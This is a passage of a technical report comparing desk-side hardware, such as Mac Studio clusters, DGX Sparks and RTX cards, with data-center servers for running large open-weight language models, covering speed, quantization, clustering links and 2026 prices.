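The speeds are in tokens per second. With the 30-billion-parameter model, the RTX 5090 is almost three times as fast as the Mac, even though it reads more bits per weight. With the larger models at 4 bits, a quarter or more of the weights don't fit in the card's 32 GB, and the Mac is six to ten times as fast. The owner can get the speed back by rounding the weights more coarsely.

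Javat and Kazakov also report that the M3 Ultra produces up to 23 times as many tokens per unit of energy as the RTX 5090. They measured this on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, which the RTX 5090 ran 1.7 times as fast, so the card must have drawn about 39 times as much power. Even if the card ran at its limit of 575 watts, the Mac would have drawn only 15 watts, less than a tenth of what Lee's machine drew with DeepSeek R1. The Mac measurement also covers only the chip. The advantage on a large model is surely much smaller.

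### What rounding costs in quality

Reducing weights from 4 bits to 2 makes the steps between possible values five times as wide. Javat and Kazakov write that 2-bit and 3-bit formats weaken a model's reasoning on complex tasks, but they measured only speed. They got 46.5 tokens per second on the RTX 5090 and 13.1 on the Mac, using versions of Llama that probably don't give equally good answers.

DeepSeek released most of R1's weights in 8 bits. At that precision the model takes up about 671 GB, too much for the Mac. Going down to 4 bits makes the steps between the values a weight can take about 17 times as wide. Patel and Singh report minimal loss for one method. The Mac tests don't contradict this, but Lee and the other testers reported speeds, not scores on a set of questions, so their results don't show how accurately a 4-bit R1 on a desk answers compared with the 8-bit version that a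 data center runs.

Software faults can reduce accuracy more than rounding does. Zhang and colleagues ran the same unrounded 16-bit model in eight programs on Apple computers and compared their scores on a classification task with those from an Nvidia A100. Six came within about 1.5 percentage points of the A100. Ollama fell nearly 30 points behind when the prompt contained worked examples, probably because it formatted them wrongly. When SomeOddCodeGuy stored the key-value cache at half its normal precision to save memory on the Mac, DeepSeek V3's answers turned to nonsense. Other models usually tolerate this, so a bug seems a likelier cause than the lower precision.

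### A long wait before the first word

The main weakness of unified-memory machines is prompt processing. For DeepSeek V3 to read a text of 15,777 tokens, about 25 pages, an M3 Ultra has to do about 1,170 trillion operations, or 74 billion per token. That would take 45 seconds at the chip's peak speed. In the test that Hardware Corner describes, the chip read 69 tokens per second and needed 227 seconds. It then wrote at 5.8 tokens per second, so a 500-token summary would take another 86 seconds. The user would wait over five minutes in total, nearly four of them before any text appears.

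Memory bandwidth doesn't limit prompt processing here. Apple's software reads the prompt in chunks, for example of 512 tokens. Even if each chunk used every expert and the chip had to fetch all 404 GB of weights, the bandwidth would allow about 1,000 tokens per second, fifteen times the measured speed.

Short demonstrations do not show how long these machines take to read long prompts. Many reports quoted 21 tokens per second for the M3 Ultra, but that figure came from a prompt of 69 tokens, which the machine read in about a second.

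Part of the delay came from immature software. In llama.cpp, the M3 Ultra at first processed DeepSeek V3's prompts at 9 tokens per second, and Hardware Corner waited 14.8 minutes for an 8,001-token prompt. After an update in April 2025, SomeOddCodeGuy measured 64 tokens per second on an M3 Ultra. The oMLX benchmark shows DeepSeek V3.2 processing a 1,000-token prompt at 210 tokens per second, but a 32,768-token prompt at only 84, which took six and a half minutes.

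The first prompt takes the longest to process. The program keeps the cache, so for a follow-up question it processes only the new text. This makes a long conversation bearable but doesn't help someone who opens a new document each time.

Nvidia's chips have units that only multiply matrices, which is most of what a language model does. By Willison's figures, these units let the DGX Spark reach 100 trillion operations per second, almost four times as many as the M3 Ultra. Tom's Hardware tested the effect by running gpt-oss-120b on each machine with 32,768 tokens of earlier text and a 2,048-token prompt, and asking for 1,024 tokens. The GB10 machine generated text more slowly than the M4 Max but finished first and used less energy for the whole task. Apple later added matrix units to its graphics processors, and claims that the M5 Ultra has up to 4.3 times the M3 Ultra's peak AI speed (Apple,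 2026).

### Holding a model and serving it

The Mac Studio holds a model of over 600 billion parameters, as Apple advertised, and runs it for one person. Serving a model means answering many requests at once, which even one person may need because a single coding assistant can send 4 to 16 requests in parallel.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on nine Mac serving programs, which accept requests and run the model. They sent 100 chat prompts and 100 longer prompts typical of AI agents to a 64 GB Mac with an M5 Pro chip, first one at a time, then 8 and 16 at once. They ran the same prompts on a DGX Spark, using the Nvidia versions of three of the programs. The main model, Qwen3-0.6B, has only 0.6 billion parameters.

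The best result on the DGX Spark came from the program vLLM. Its total output on chat prompts rose by a factor of 7.7, from 103 tokens per second with one request to 796 with sixteen. Reading the 1.2 GB of weights separately for each token would limit the machine to about 230 tokens per second, so the gain comes from processing the requests in one batch. On the Mac, the best program's output rose by a factor of 3.7 on chat prompts and 2.7 on agent prompts. Most others gained less than 30%, slowed down or crashed. Only three of the nine programs completed at least 90 of the 100 requests at every load, matched the A100's scores and could run two newer models.

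The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the DGX Spark's chip from that of its more mature software, and results on such a small model are weak evidence about large ones. A smaller test with Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model with 27 billion parameters, is closer to what people run. At 8 bits on the same Mac, going from one request to four raised the total output by only 24% to 33%, to between 4.7 and 5.9 tokens per second. In the oMLX benchmark, running two simultaneous requests to DeepSeek V3.2 on the M3 Ultra raised the total output from 19.3 to 26.4 tokens per second, or about 13 for each user.

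Simultaneous requests also compete for memory with everything else on the computer. Zhang and colleagues sent prompts of 30,000, 5,000 and 10 tokens to MLX's own serving program, which padded all three to the longest prompt's length and so processed 90,000 positions for 35,010 real tokens. A Mac with 64 GB handled the batch, but one with 32 GB had to compress its memory constantly and, without giving an error message, took 2.5 times as long as when it processed the prompts one at a time.

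In a data center, the same kind of model serves far more people. DeepSeek runs its V3 and R1 models on servers with eight H800 chips each. By its own figures, the service read 608 billion tokens and wrote 168 billion in one day, at an average of 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). That is only slightly faster than Lee's Mac, but at 21 tokens per second each, about 93,000 answers were in progress at once, on average.

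DeepSeek uses separate servers for reading prompts and writing answers. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* gives DeepSeek's figures for one server as 73,700 tokens per second when reading, including text already in the cache, and 14,800 when writing. At those rates the day's work takes about 95 servers for reading and 131 for writing, so each server supports roughly 400 answers at once, or 50 per chip. Matching one server would take 400 Mac Studios, which would cost $3.8 million, while an eight-chip server costs a few hundred thousand dollars.

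Independent tests gave results of similar magnitude. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second for each server of eight H100s. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports 5,700 for each server of eight H20s, so each H20 produced tokens as fast as about 40 Macs.

The advantage shrinks if every user wants a fast answer, because an operator then has to put fewer users in each batch. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* and *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* measure this trade-off for the H100 and the newer Nvidia B300, with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. The table counts both tokens read and tokens written. The Mac's row is calculated from the oMLX results for DeepSeek V3.2 with one user.

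| Hardware | Writing speed for each user | Total tokens per second, per chip |
|---|---|---|
| M3 Ultra Mac Studio | 15 | about 80 |
| Nvidia H100 | 50 | 74 |
| Nvidia H100 | 30 | 116 |
| Nvidia B300 | 50 | 1,779 |
| Nvidia B300 | 30 | 2,207 |

A single H100 cannot hold the model, and when a group of them serves each user at 50 tokens per second, each chip processes no more text than one Mac. The highest throughput SemiAnalysis measured on the H100 in any setup was 1,376 tokens per second per chip, more than eighteen times as much. Each B300 processes over twenty times as much text as the Mac at 30 or 50 tokens per second per user, and its highest measured throughput was 15,868 tokens per second.

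A company that sells access to a model has to care about this total because it determines the cost of each answer, but a person with a private copy doesn't. Running continuously at Lee's speed, one Mac Studio generates about 1.5 million tokens a day, and no provider can see the prompts or cut off the account.

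## 2024–2026: Linking Macs and workstations to run larger models

Some open-weight models are too large for any single desktop computer. DeepSeek R1 takes about 671 GB at 8 bits, and Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes more than 600 GB even at 4 bits. The largest Mac has 512 GB of memory. An owner can run such a model by linking several machines and giving each one part of the weights. The group's speed depends on where the software divides the model.

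### Splitting a model by layers

A language model passes each token through a series of layers, 61 in the case of DeepSeek V3. The simplest way to split DeepSeek V3 between two machines is to put layers 1 to 30 on one and layers 31 to 61 on the other. The first machine runs a token through its layers and sends the intermediate result to the second, which finishes the calculation, picks the next token and sends it back.

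That intermediate result is a list of 7,168 numbers, or about 14 KB at 16 bits each. This is small enough that nearly any link would be fast enough. Thunderbolt 5, the cable connection on recent high-end Macs, moves 10 GB/s in each direction, so the transfer takes about 1.4 microseconds.

When two linked machines serve one user, each waits while the other works. The time per token is therefore the sum of both machines' times, the same as on a single machine with enough memory for the whole model. Two users can keep both machines busy, which raises total output, but neither gets an answer faster.

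### Splitting within each layer

Software can also split every layer across the machines, so that they all work on the same token at once. Each machine holds a slice of the layer's weights and calculates a partial result, and the machines must add these results together before any of them can continue. This happens about twice per layer, so DeepSeek V3, which has 61 layers, needs about 122 exchanges for every token.

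The table compares the two methods of linking two Macs to run DeepSeek V3. Ordinary networking over Thunderbolt has a delay of about 0.3 milliseconds, and Apple's newer method, released in December 2025, reduces it to less than 0.05 milliseconds.

| For each token written | Split by layers | Split within layers |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 2 | 122 |
| Data each machine sends | up to 14 KB | 1.75 MB |
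| Time to send it at 10 GB/s | 0.001 ms | 0.18 ms |
| Total delay at 0.3 ms per exchange | 0.6 ms | 37 ms |
| Total delay at 0.05 ms per exchange | 0.1 ms | 6 ms |

An M3 Ultra Mac Studio takes about 47 milliseconds per token on this model. Two could at best cut that to 24. With 37 milliseconds of added delay, the pair would be slower than one machine, but with 6 it would be about 1.6 times as fast. The 0.18 milliseconds of sending time makes almost no difference in either case.

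A 10 GB/s link sends 500 KB in 0.05 milliseconds, so delay is the main limit on smaller messages and bandwidth on larger ones. One exchange for DeepSeek V3 reaches 500 KB when it covers about 35 tokens. Messages are far smaller than that when the model writes an answer for a single user, one token at a time. They are larger when the software processes a prompt, because it reads hundreds of tokens at once, or when a server writes for hundreds of people.

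### The first Mac clusters

EXO Labs, the company behind the EXO software, linked eight Mac minis soon after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. Each had an M4 Pro chip and 64 GB of memory, for a total of 512 GB. The speeds below are EXO Labs' own figures, from *Running DeepSeek V3 671B on M4 Mac Mini Cluster*. The last column is calculated from the M4 Pro's memory bandwidth of 273 GB/s, assuming the machines ran one at a time.

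| Model at 4 bits | Wait for the first token | Tokens per second | Ceiling if split by layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, 671 billion (37 billion active) | 2.9 seconds | 5.37 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion, dense | 29.7 seconds | 0.88 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion, dense | 3.1 seconds | 3.89 | 8 |

The results suggest that EXO split the models by layers. If all eight machines had worked on each layer together, the ceiling for the 405-billion-parameter model would have been about 11 tokens per second rather than 1.3. The smallest model fits on one Mac mini, and Javat and Kazakov measured 5.1 tokens per second for it on a single M4 Pro. The cluster was therefore slower than one of its own machines, although the two tests used different software. The cluster did add memory, which DeepSeek V3 could use at a tolerable speed because of its mixture-of-experts design.

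In March 2025, two M3 Ultra Mac Studios with 512 GB each ran DeepSeek R1 at its original 8 bits. *Can Apple's M3 Ultra Mac Studio Run Full‑Scale DeepSeek R1*, published by Java Tech Enthusiast, reports 11 tokens per second and a theoretical limit of about 20. It is a repost that links to Alex Cheema of EXO Labs, so this figure also comes from the developer. The figure is plausible because an M3 Ultra can read the 37 GB of active 8-bit weights about 22 times per second, and a single Mac Studio also reached half of its theoretical limit with the 4-bit version.

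Java Tech Enthusiast puts the cost of the pair at about 150,000 yuan and compares it with almost a million yuan for six or seven Nvidia A100s. But seven A100s have at most 560 GB of memory, which isn't enough for the 8-bit model, so the comparison understates the cost of the Nvidia hardware needed to run it.

### Direct memory access over Thunderbolt 5

In December 2025 Apple added remote direct memory access, or RDMA, to macOS 26.2. Ordinary networking passes data through the operating system on both machines, which delays every message. RDMA instead lets the Thunderbolt controller copy incoming data straight into memory that the receiving program has set aside. According to Apple's developer note *TN3205*, RDMA works on Macs with Thunderbolt 5, and the owner has to restart the computer in recovery mode to turn it on.

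According to the technical note, the hardware supports only paired messages, and a transfer can't start until the receiving program has prepared a space of matching size. One Mac therefore can't access another's memory on its own, although Apple markets a shared memory pool and AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost* describes one Mac reading another's memory directly. The software still has to split the model and schedule every exchange.

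Apple lent reviewer Jeff Geerling four M3 Ultra Mac Studios, two with 512 GB of memory and two with 256 GB, worth just under $40,000 together. In *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* (2025), Geerling reports that RDMA cut the delay between the machines from 0.3 milliseconds to less than 0.05. He compared EXO, which uses RDMA and divides each layer of a model among the machines, with llama.cpp, which gives each machine whole layers and uses ordinary networking. AppleInsider lists the speeds from his charts.

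| Model | Software | One Mac | Two Macs | Four Macs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | llama.cpp | 20.4 | 17.2 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | EXO with RDMA | 19.5 | 26.2 | 31.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, 671 billion | EXO with RDMA | 21.1 | 27.8 | 32.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | llama.cpp | Does not fit | 18.5 | Not listed |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | EXO with RDMA | Does not fit | 21.6 | 28.3 |

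With llama.cpp, the time per token on Qwen3 rose by about 9 milliseconds on two Macs and 17 on four. The link's 0.3-millisecond delay explains only a small part of the increase, so most of it must come from the software that passes work from one machine to the next.

Max Weinbach, an analyst at the research firm Creative Strategies, tested a cluster with the same memory, also on loan from Apple. *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* (Weinbach, 2025) reports 25 tokens per second for Kimi K2 with RDMA and 5 without it. The fivefold gain overstates what RDMA adds. The slow result presumably comes from splitting each layer across the Macs over ordinary networking, which is the worst combination. An owner without RDMA would put whole layers on each Mac instead, and Geerling got 18.5 tokens per second that way from two Macs.

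Weinbach's cluster drew less than 450 watts. He estimates that a server with Nvidia's B200 chips would produce at least 50 times as much text, using 50 times the power. But an eight-chip B200 server draws at most about 14 kilowatts, or 32 times as much as the cluster, so if he is right about the output, the server uses less energy per token. Weinbach says that buying the cluster to run Kimi K2 for one person makes no sense, because paying a provider for each token is cheaper.

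Geerling worked with prerelease software and had to restart the machines often. When he ran a standard supercomputer benchmark over Thunderbolt without RDMA, both linked Macs crashed within minutes.

Zhang and colleagues later tested a smaller cluster of two M4 Pro Mac minis. They used a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model at 8 bits, which fits on one machine, so the second could help only by adding speed, not by adding memory. After a 512-token prompt, splitting the model within layers over RDMA raised EXO's writing speed from 66.8 to 87.0 tokens per second. Apple's MLX rose from 49.3 to 63.3, while llama.cpp, splitting by layers, fell from 40.0 to 32.4. EXO and MLX both sped up about 1.3 times, so the researchers' ties to EXO Labs don't seem to matter here.

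That gain depended on RDMA. Adding a second Mac mini saved EXO about 3.5 milliseconds per token. At the old delay of 0.3 milliseconds per exchange, a dozen exchanges would have cancelled the saving, and the model needs dozens for each token.

Prompt processing sped up more. With EXO, the time to read a 4,096-token prompt fell from 4.5 seconds to 2.5, a speedup of 1.8 times, compared with 1.7 times for a 16,384-token prompt. Reading a prompt is mostly arithmetic, which divides well between machines.

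### How many machines are worth linking

Geerling's results make it possible to estimate where the gains end. Suppose that part of the time per token stays the same however many Macs share the work, while the rest divides evenly among them:

time per token = fixed part + divisible part ÷ number of Macs

For DeepSeek V3.1, the results for two and four Macs imply that each token takes a fixed time of about 26 milliseconds, plus about 21 milliseconds of work that can be divided among the Macs. The predicted speed on a single Mac is therefore 21.6 tokens per second, and Geerling measured 21.1. For Qwen3, the fixed and divisible times are 25 and 27 milliseconds, and the predicted speed is 19.3 tokens per second against a measured 19.5. For Kimi K2, the fixed time is about 24 milliseconds, but no single-Mac result exists to check it against.

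With these values, doubling the cluster from four Macs to eight would raise the speed of the three models to between 33 and 36 tokens per second, a gain of 9% to 18% for twice the money. No number of Macs would exceed about 41 tokens per second. This extrapolates from a handful of measurements, but the pattern is probably real because the fixed part is so similar across three different models.

The link seems to contribute little to the fixed part, since nearly the same value also fits the speed of a single Mac, which exchanges no data with other machines. A more likely cause is the fixed delay inside the graphics processor that also slows a single Mac, because every machine incurs the full delay when processing its own slice. Better software could reduce this delay.

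Cabling is a second limit. There are no switches for Thunderbolt 5, so for the shortest delay each Mac needs a cable to every other Mac. Connecting four Macs this way takes six cables and uses three ports on each machine. Apple's technical note describes five Mac minis connected in a ring, because each has only three ports. Macs that aren't neighbors in the ring can communicate only through the machines between them, and the application has to forward the data, which adds delay. The M5 Ultra Mac Studio has six Thunderbolt 5 ports, enough in principle to connect seven machines directly with 21 cables. By the end of 2025, Geerling had seen no clusters larger than four Macs.

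The limit is less restrictive for owners who need memory rather than speed. Four M5 Ultra machines with 512 GB each have 2 TB in total, more than three times what Kimi K2 Thinking takes up.

### Apple's claim of a threefold gain

When Apple introduced the M5 Ultra in August 2026, it claimed that four linked machines run AI models up to three times as fast as one. Apple based the claim on its own test in July, and the announcement doesn't name the model used (Apple, 2026). The claim was still on Apple's *Mac Studio* page in November.

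Geerling's four M3 Ultras ran DeepSeek V3.1 only 1.5 times as fast as one, and Qwen3 1.6 times. For four machines to run three times as fast as one, the fixed part can take no more than a ninth of the time one machine needs for a token. In the DeepSeek test it took more than half. A large gain is harder to get with M5 Ultras on this kind of model, because their memory bandwidth is 50% higher, which shortens the divisible part. With the same fixed part, four M5 Ultras would generate text only about 1.4 times as fast as one.

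Apple's figure could still be correct for other work. One M5 Ultra needs 169 milliseconds per token just to read the weights of a dense model with 405 billion parameters at 4 bits. If the fixed part stayed at about 25 milliseconds, four machines would be 2.9 times as fast. Prompt processing might also come close to three times, because it divided well between two Mac minis. So "up to three times" probably describes a dense model or prompt processing, or else software that has improved since Geerling's tests. It is a poor guide to how fast four Macs generate text with the mixture-of-experts models that most owners would want to run.

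### Linked DGX Sparks

Nvidia advertises that two DGX Sparks, linked through their network ports, can run models with up to 405 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, such a model takes up 202.5 GB, which fits in the pair's 256 GB of memory. But a dense model of that size would run slowly. The two Sparks could read its weights at most 2.7 times per second if they shared the work within every layer, and only 1.35 times if they took turns. One M3 Ultra could read them four times per second.

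Geerling compared a single M3 Ultra with two linked Dell computers built on the same GB10 chip as the DGX Spark. The Mac performed better and was more efficient, as expected given its bandwidth of 819 GB/s, compared with 546 GB/s for the two Dells together. By late 2026 the Mac's advantage had grown. Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple's Mac Studio* lists one Dell GB10 computer at about $10,000 and an M5 Ultra Mac Studio with 256 GB at $12,300. Two Dells would cost about $20,000 for the same amount of memory and have less than half the Mac's bandwidth.

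The Spark's port is better suited to larger groups because it uses a standard network connector, so owners can connect several machines through a switch instead of running a cable between every pair. Geerling wished for the same port on the Mac because it would allow clusters of more than four. Slow machines such as the Spark should also gain more from linking than fast ones, because they spend a larger share of their time reading the weights, and linked machines divide that work.

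EXO Labs has also combined the two kinds of machine. A DGX Spark, which is faster at arithmetic, reads the prompt, and then an M3 Ultra, which has more memory bandwidth, writes the answer. The Spark sends the key-value cache to the M3 Ultra once, over an ordinary 10-gigabit Ethernet cable, so the machines don't need to exchange data for each token. According to Willison, the Spark can start sending the cache for the early layers while it is still calculating the later ones.

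A calculation for Llama 3 70B shows that such a slow cable is enough. A 10,000-token prompt produces a cache of about 3.2 GB, which takes 2.5 seconds to send, while reading the prompt takes at least 14 seconds on the Spark and 54 on the Mac. But each machine must hold the whole model, so the pair can't run anything that doesn't fit in the Spark's 128 GB.

### Link speeds from Thunderbolt to NVLink

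The table gives the speed of each link in one direction. The measured Thunderbolt rate is Geerling's, and the other figures are manufacturers' specifications. Apple also advertises 120 gigabits per second for Thunderbolt 5, but that mode is faster in one direction than the other. With RDMA, the reported link speed is 80 gigabits per second, or 10 GB/s.

| Link | What it connects | GB/s in one direction | Compared with Thunderbolt 5 |
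|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderbolt 5, measured | Two Macs | 6–7.5 | 0.6–0.75 |
| Thunderbolt 5, rated | Two Macs | 10 | 1 |
| DGX Spark network port | Two or more Sparks | 25 | 2.5 |
| PCIe 4.0, 16 lanes | Cards in one PC | 32 | 3.2 |
| Server network, per Nvidia H100 | Servers in a data center | 50 | 5 |
| PCIe 5.0, 16 lanes | Cards in one PC | 64 | 6.4 |
| NVLink, Blackwell generation | Chips in one server or rack | 900 | 90 |
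| NVLink, Rubin generation | Chips in one rack | 1,800 | 180 |

NVLink in the newest data-center systems is 28 times as fast as the fastest link in an ordinary PC and 72 times as fast as the DGX Spark's port. The comparison with Thunderbolt is slightly unfair because the NVLink figures count all the links on a chip, while the Thunderbolt figure counts only one cable. If all six ports on an M5 Ultra can run at full speed at once, they could send 60 GB/s, and Rubin's NVLink would still be 30 times as fast. Counted in both directions, the Mac's six ports reach 120 GB/s, a fifth of the 600 GB/s in the 2022 export rule.

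The gap between desk-side and data-center links is much smaller outside the rack. The network that connects H100 servers gives each chip only twice the bandwidth of a Spark's port, and the Spark's network adapter belongs to the same Nvidia product generation. The Spark's link is also reasonably fast relative to its memory, which is about 11 times as fast, the same ratio as between memory and NVLink on a Rubin chip. By comparison, an M5 Ultra's memory is 120 times as fast as a single Thunderbolt cable.

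### When the link is the limit

One of the widest physical gaps between consumer and data-center hardware is the speed of the links between chips. A gaming card can do as much arithmetic as some data-center chips, and the largest Mac has more memory than Nvidia's Rubin chip, but no consumer machine has a link comparable to NVLink. The gap matters more for some workloads than for others.

In the simplest kind of training on several machines, each machine holds a copy of the model and works on its own batch of text. After each step, the machines combine their corrections to all the weights. For a model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits, each machine must send at least 140 GB per step. That takes 14 seconds over Thunderbolt 5, 5.6 seconds over the Spark's port and 0.16 seconds over Blackwell's NVLink. A training run needs many thousands of steps. When two Macs share each layer of DeepSeek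 V3, generating text moves 1.75 MB per token between them. One training step therefore moves as much data as generating 80,000 tokens, which would take a pair of M3 Ultras about 50 minutes.

Training is possible even over slow links. Researchers have trained models of up to about ten billion parameters over ordinary internet connections by combining the machines' updates to the model only about once every hundred steps. With that method, computing speed would limit a group of desk-side machines long before their links did.

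Serving many users also needs a fast link. DeepSeek reports that one of its eight-chip servers generates 14,800 tokens per second. At the same 1.75 MB per token, that would require 26 GB/s, more than twice what a Thunderbolt 5 cable can carry. A single user who gets 30 tokens per second needs about 0.05 GB/s, half a percent of the cable's capacity.

Prompt processing falls in between, and the link will matter more there as chips get faster. The M5 Ultra is up to four times as fast at arithmetic as the M3 Ultra, but it still uses Thunderbolt 5. If two Macs share each layer, each must send 17.5 GB to process a 10,000-token prompt with DeepSeek V3, which takes about 2.5 seconds at the speed Geerling measured. The arithmetic takes at least 14 seconds on two M3 Ultras, but might take little more than 3 seconds on two M5 Ultras at the peak speed Apple claims. Actual arithmetic is slower than the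 peak, so the link's share of the total time is not yet as large as in this estimate.

A limit on link speed would therefore separate machines suited to large-scale training and serving from those that aren't, but it would be a poor guide to which models someone can run privately. Two or more Macs linked by cables 90 times slower than NVLink generate 20 to 30 tokens per second with a trillion-parameter model. Such a limit would also miss some data-center products. Nvidia's L40S has no NVLink, and Qualcomm designed the AI200 to use PCIe between its cards.

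People can also build a cluster from machines bought for other work. Weinbach points out that four colleagues might each have a Mac Studio for video or engineering work and link them to run a large model. The machines needn't be identical. An Apple support engineer, answering a question in Apple's *Different architecture M-chip connected over RDMA for inference*, expects that a MacBook Pro with an M5 Pro chip can connect to an M3 Ultra Mac Studio over RDMA. RDMA over Thunderbolt may also spread beyond Macs. Hellas' *Bonus Round I*, a post by developers who built their own version for Linux computers, reports a delay of about 0.007 milliseconds at about 48 gigabits per second.

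Weinbach also suggests linking 20 to 30 office computers over Ethernet or Wi-Fi, which EXO supports, but that would be much slower. If 25 machines split a model by layers and each hand-off over Wi-Fi took 4 milliseconds, the hand-offs alone would take a tenth of a second per token, limiting the group to at most ten tokens per second.

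## 2026: Faster desk-side machines during a memory shortage

Linking two Macs lets them process long prompts faster, but most owners have only one. On August 25, 2026, Apple announced a Mac Studio with a new chip, the M5 Ultra, that processes prompts much faster on its own. The machine has up to 512 GB of unified memory, the same maximum as the 2025 M3 Ultra model, and about 50% more memory bandwidth, at 1.2 TB/s. The graphics processor still has up to 80 cores, but each core now includes a matrix unit like those that speed up prompt processing on Nvidia's chips.

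Apple claims that the M5 Ultra has up to 4.3 times the M3 Ultra's peak AI speed and processes prompts up to four times as fast. In another announcement that day, Apple (2026) put the gain in peak speed at up to 4.5 times. Both figures come from Apple's own tests. If Willison's figure of 26 trillion operations per second for the M3 Ultra's peak is right, a 4.3-fold gain means about 112 trillion, slightly more than a DGX Spark and slightly less than an RTX Pro 6000.

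### How much shorter the wait is

An M3 Ultra took six and a half minutes to read a 32,768-token prompt with DeepSeek V3.2, and would then need another 39 seconds to write a 500-token summary. If the M5 Ultra reads four times as fast and writes 1.5 times as fast, the same job would take about two minutes instead of seven, with about 98 seconds spent reading and 26 writing.

Independent tests suggest that such gains are real but depend heavily on software. Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026) compares an RTX 5090 with the M5 Max, which is half of an M5 Ultra. Both ran dense models of similar size, and the speeds are in tokens per second.

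| Length of text | M5 Max, reading | RTX 5090, reading | M5 Max, writing | RTX 5090, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 811 | 2,884 | 23.6 | 49.1 |
| 16,000 tokens | 686 | 2,657 | 20.3 | 47.0 |
| 32,000 tokens | 591 | 2,297 | 14.9 | 44.7 |

An M5 Ultra that doubled the M5 Max's results would read a 32,000-token prompt at about 1,180 tokens per second, half the RTX 5090's speed. The M5 Max's generation speed fell by 37% between the shortest and longest prompts, and the RTX 5090's by only 9%. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, the growing key-value cache would slow both by roughly the same proportion, so Apple's chip or its software probably loses time somewhere else. The RTX 5090 couldn't load a 64,000-token context, but the M5 Max could.

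In November 2026 Tom's Hardware tested an M5 Ultra with 256 GB against a single Dell GB10 computer by replaying recorded sessions of AI agents. Most of the work in this test is prompt processing, so the Mac's fourfold lead in memory bandwidth matters little. With Qwen 3.8 27B, a dense model, the Mac finished in just under half the time and used about 16% less energy, so it must have drawn around 1.7 times as much power while it ran.

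The result reversed with larger models. Tom's Hardware ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 2 bits per weight, on the Mac and on two linked Dells. The Mac took 10 to 25 minutes to read the longest prompts, and the Dells took less than five. The Dells ran a faster program, TensorFold, and used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. The Mac had to use llama.cpp, and its 256 GB of memory couldn't hold both models.

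A version of TensorFold was available for running another large model, GLM 5.3 Flash, on the Mac. With it, the Mac wrote about three times as fast as with llama.cpp, and its reading speed came much closer to that of the two Dells. The 25-minute wait was therefore probably due more to llama.cpp in November 2026 than to the chip. Owners can still use only the software that exists for the model they want to run.

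General reviews report a much smaller gain. Engadget's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* found the new machine roughly 20% to 30% faster than the M3 Ultra across standard benchmarks. This is consistent with Apple's larger figures because few of those benchmarks depend on multiplying large matrices. A video editor therefore gets much less for the money than someone who runs language models. Viticci (2026), in *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review*, compared the machine with his own 512 GB M3 Ultra and a gaming PC with an RTX 5090. His AI agents started to answer sooner than on the M3 Ultra and didn't slow down drastically in long sessions, although the RTX 5090 still had an advantage. Xataka's *Mac Studio M5 Ultra (256 GB), análisis*, written after more than a month with the machine, warns that the first word of an answer about a 128,000-token document can still take minutes to appear.

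### The 512 GB version

The new Mac Studio reached buyers on September 22 with up to 256 GB. All the M5 Ultra reviews above used that version because Apple didn't offer the 512 GB model until October 28. Orders then opened at $22,299, with delivery in seven to eight weeks, according to Appleosophy's *Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM now available; starts at $22,299* (2026). TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026) gives an earlier window, from late November to early December. Both estimates put the first deliveries before the end of the year. By November 10 the wait for a Mac Studio had grown to 13 to 15 weeks, according to Tom's Hardware, so a new order was expected to arrive in February 2027.

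The M3 Ultra version with 512 GB cost $9,499 in March 2025, $12,800 less than the M5 Ultra version. Most of the difference is memory. Going from 96 GB to 512 GB added $4,000 to the price of the M3 Ultra, or $9.62 per added gigabyte, and adds $15,500 to the price of the M5 Ultra, or $37.26 per added gigabyte.

TechRadar calculates that a Mac Studio buyer pays $25 per gigabyte to go from 96 GB to 256 GB of memory, and $45 per gigabyte to go from there to 512 GB. Pandey (2026) points out in *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price* that two 256 GB machines now cost less than one with 512 GB. With the same chip and 1 TB of storage, the pair costs $21,598. The pair also has twice the total bandwidth and arithmetic speed, but the model has to be split between the two machines over a cable.

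One machine may not have enough memory. Meta's open-weight model Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and takes up about 493 GB at 4 bits. According to TechRadar, Apple's machine learning team says the model can't run on a single Mac once working memory is added. Meta's setup guide covers two Macs with 512 GB each or four with 256 GB each.

### What the shortage did to prices

For seven months of 2026, nobody could order a new 512 GB Mac from Apple. Apple dropped that option from the M3 Ultra in March and raised the price of the 256 GB upgrade from $1,600 to $2,000. In May it dropped the 256 GB option too, leaving only 96 GB. At the end of June it raised the price of the 96 GB version by $1,300 to $5,299. Apple said it had "never seen a component price increase this much, this quickly".

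The table compares launch prices with late-2026 prices. The Mac rows compare the M3 Ultra with the M5 Ultra, so part of the price increase reflects a better chip. The other rows compare the same product, or a nearly identical one, at two dates.

| Hardware | Launch price | Price in late 2026 | Increase | Price per GB of memory, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Studio Ultra, 512 GB | $9,499 | $22,299 | 2.3 times | $44 |
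| Mac Studio Ultra, 256 GB, 2 TB storage | $7,499 | $11,299 | 1.5 times | $44 |
| DGX Spark or Dell equivalent, 128 GB | $3,999 | about $10,000 | 2.5 times | $78 |
| RTX Pro 6000, 96 GB | about $8,500 | $16,000 | 1.9 times | $167 |
| RTX 5090, 32 GB | $1,999 | $8,500 | 4.3 times | $266 |

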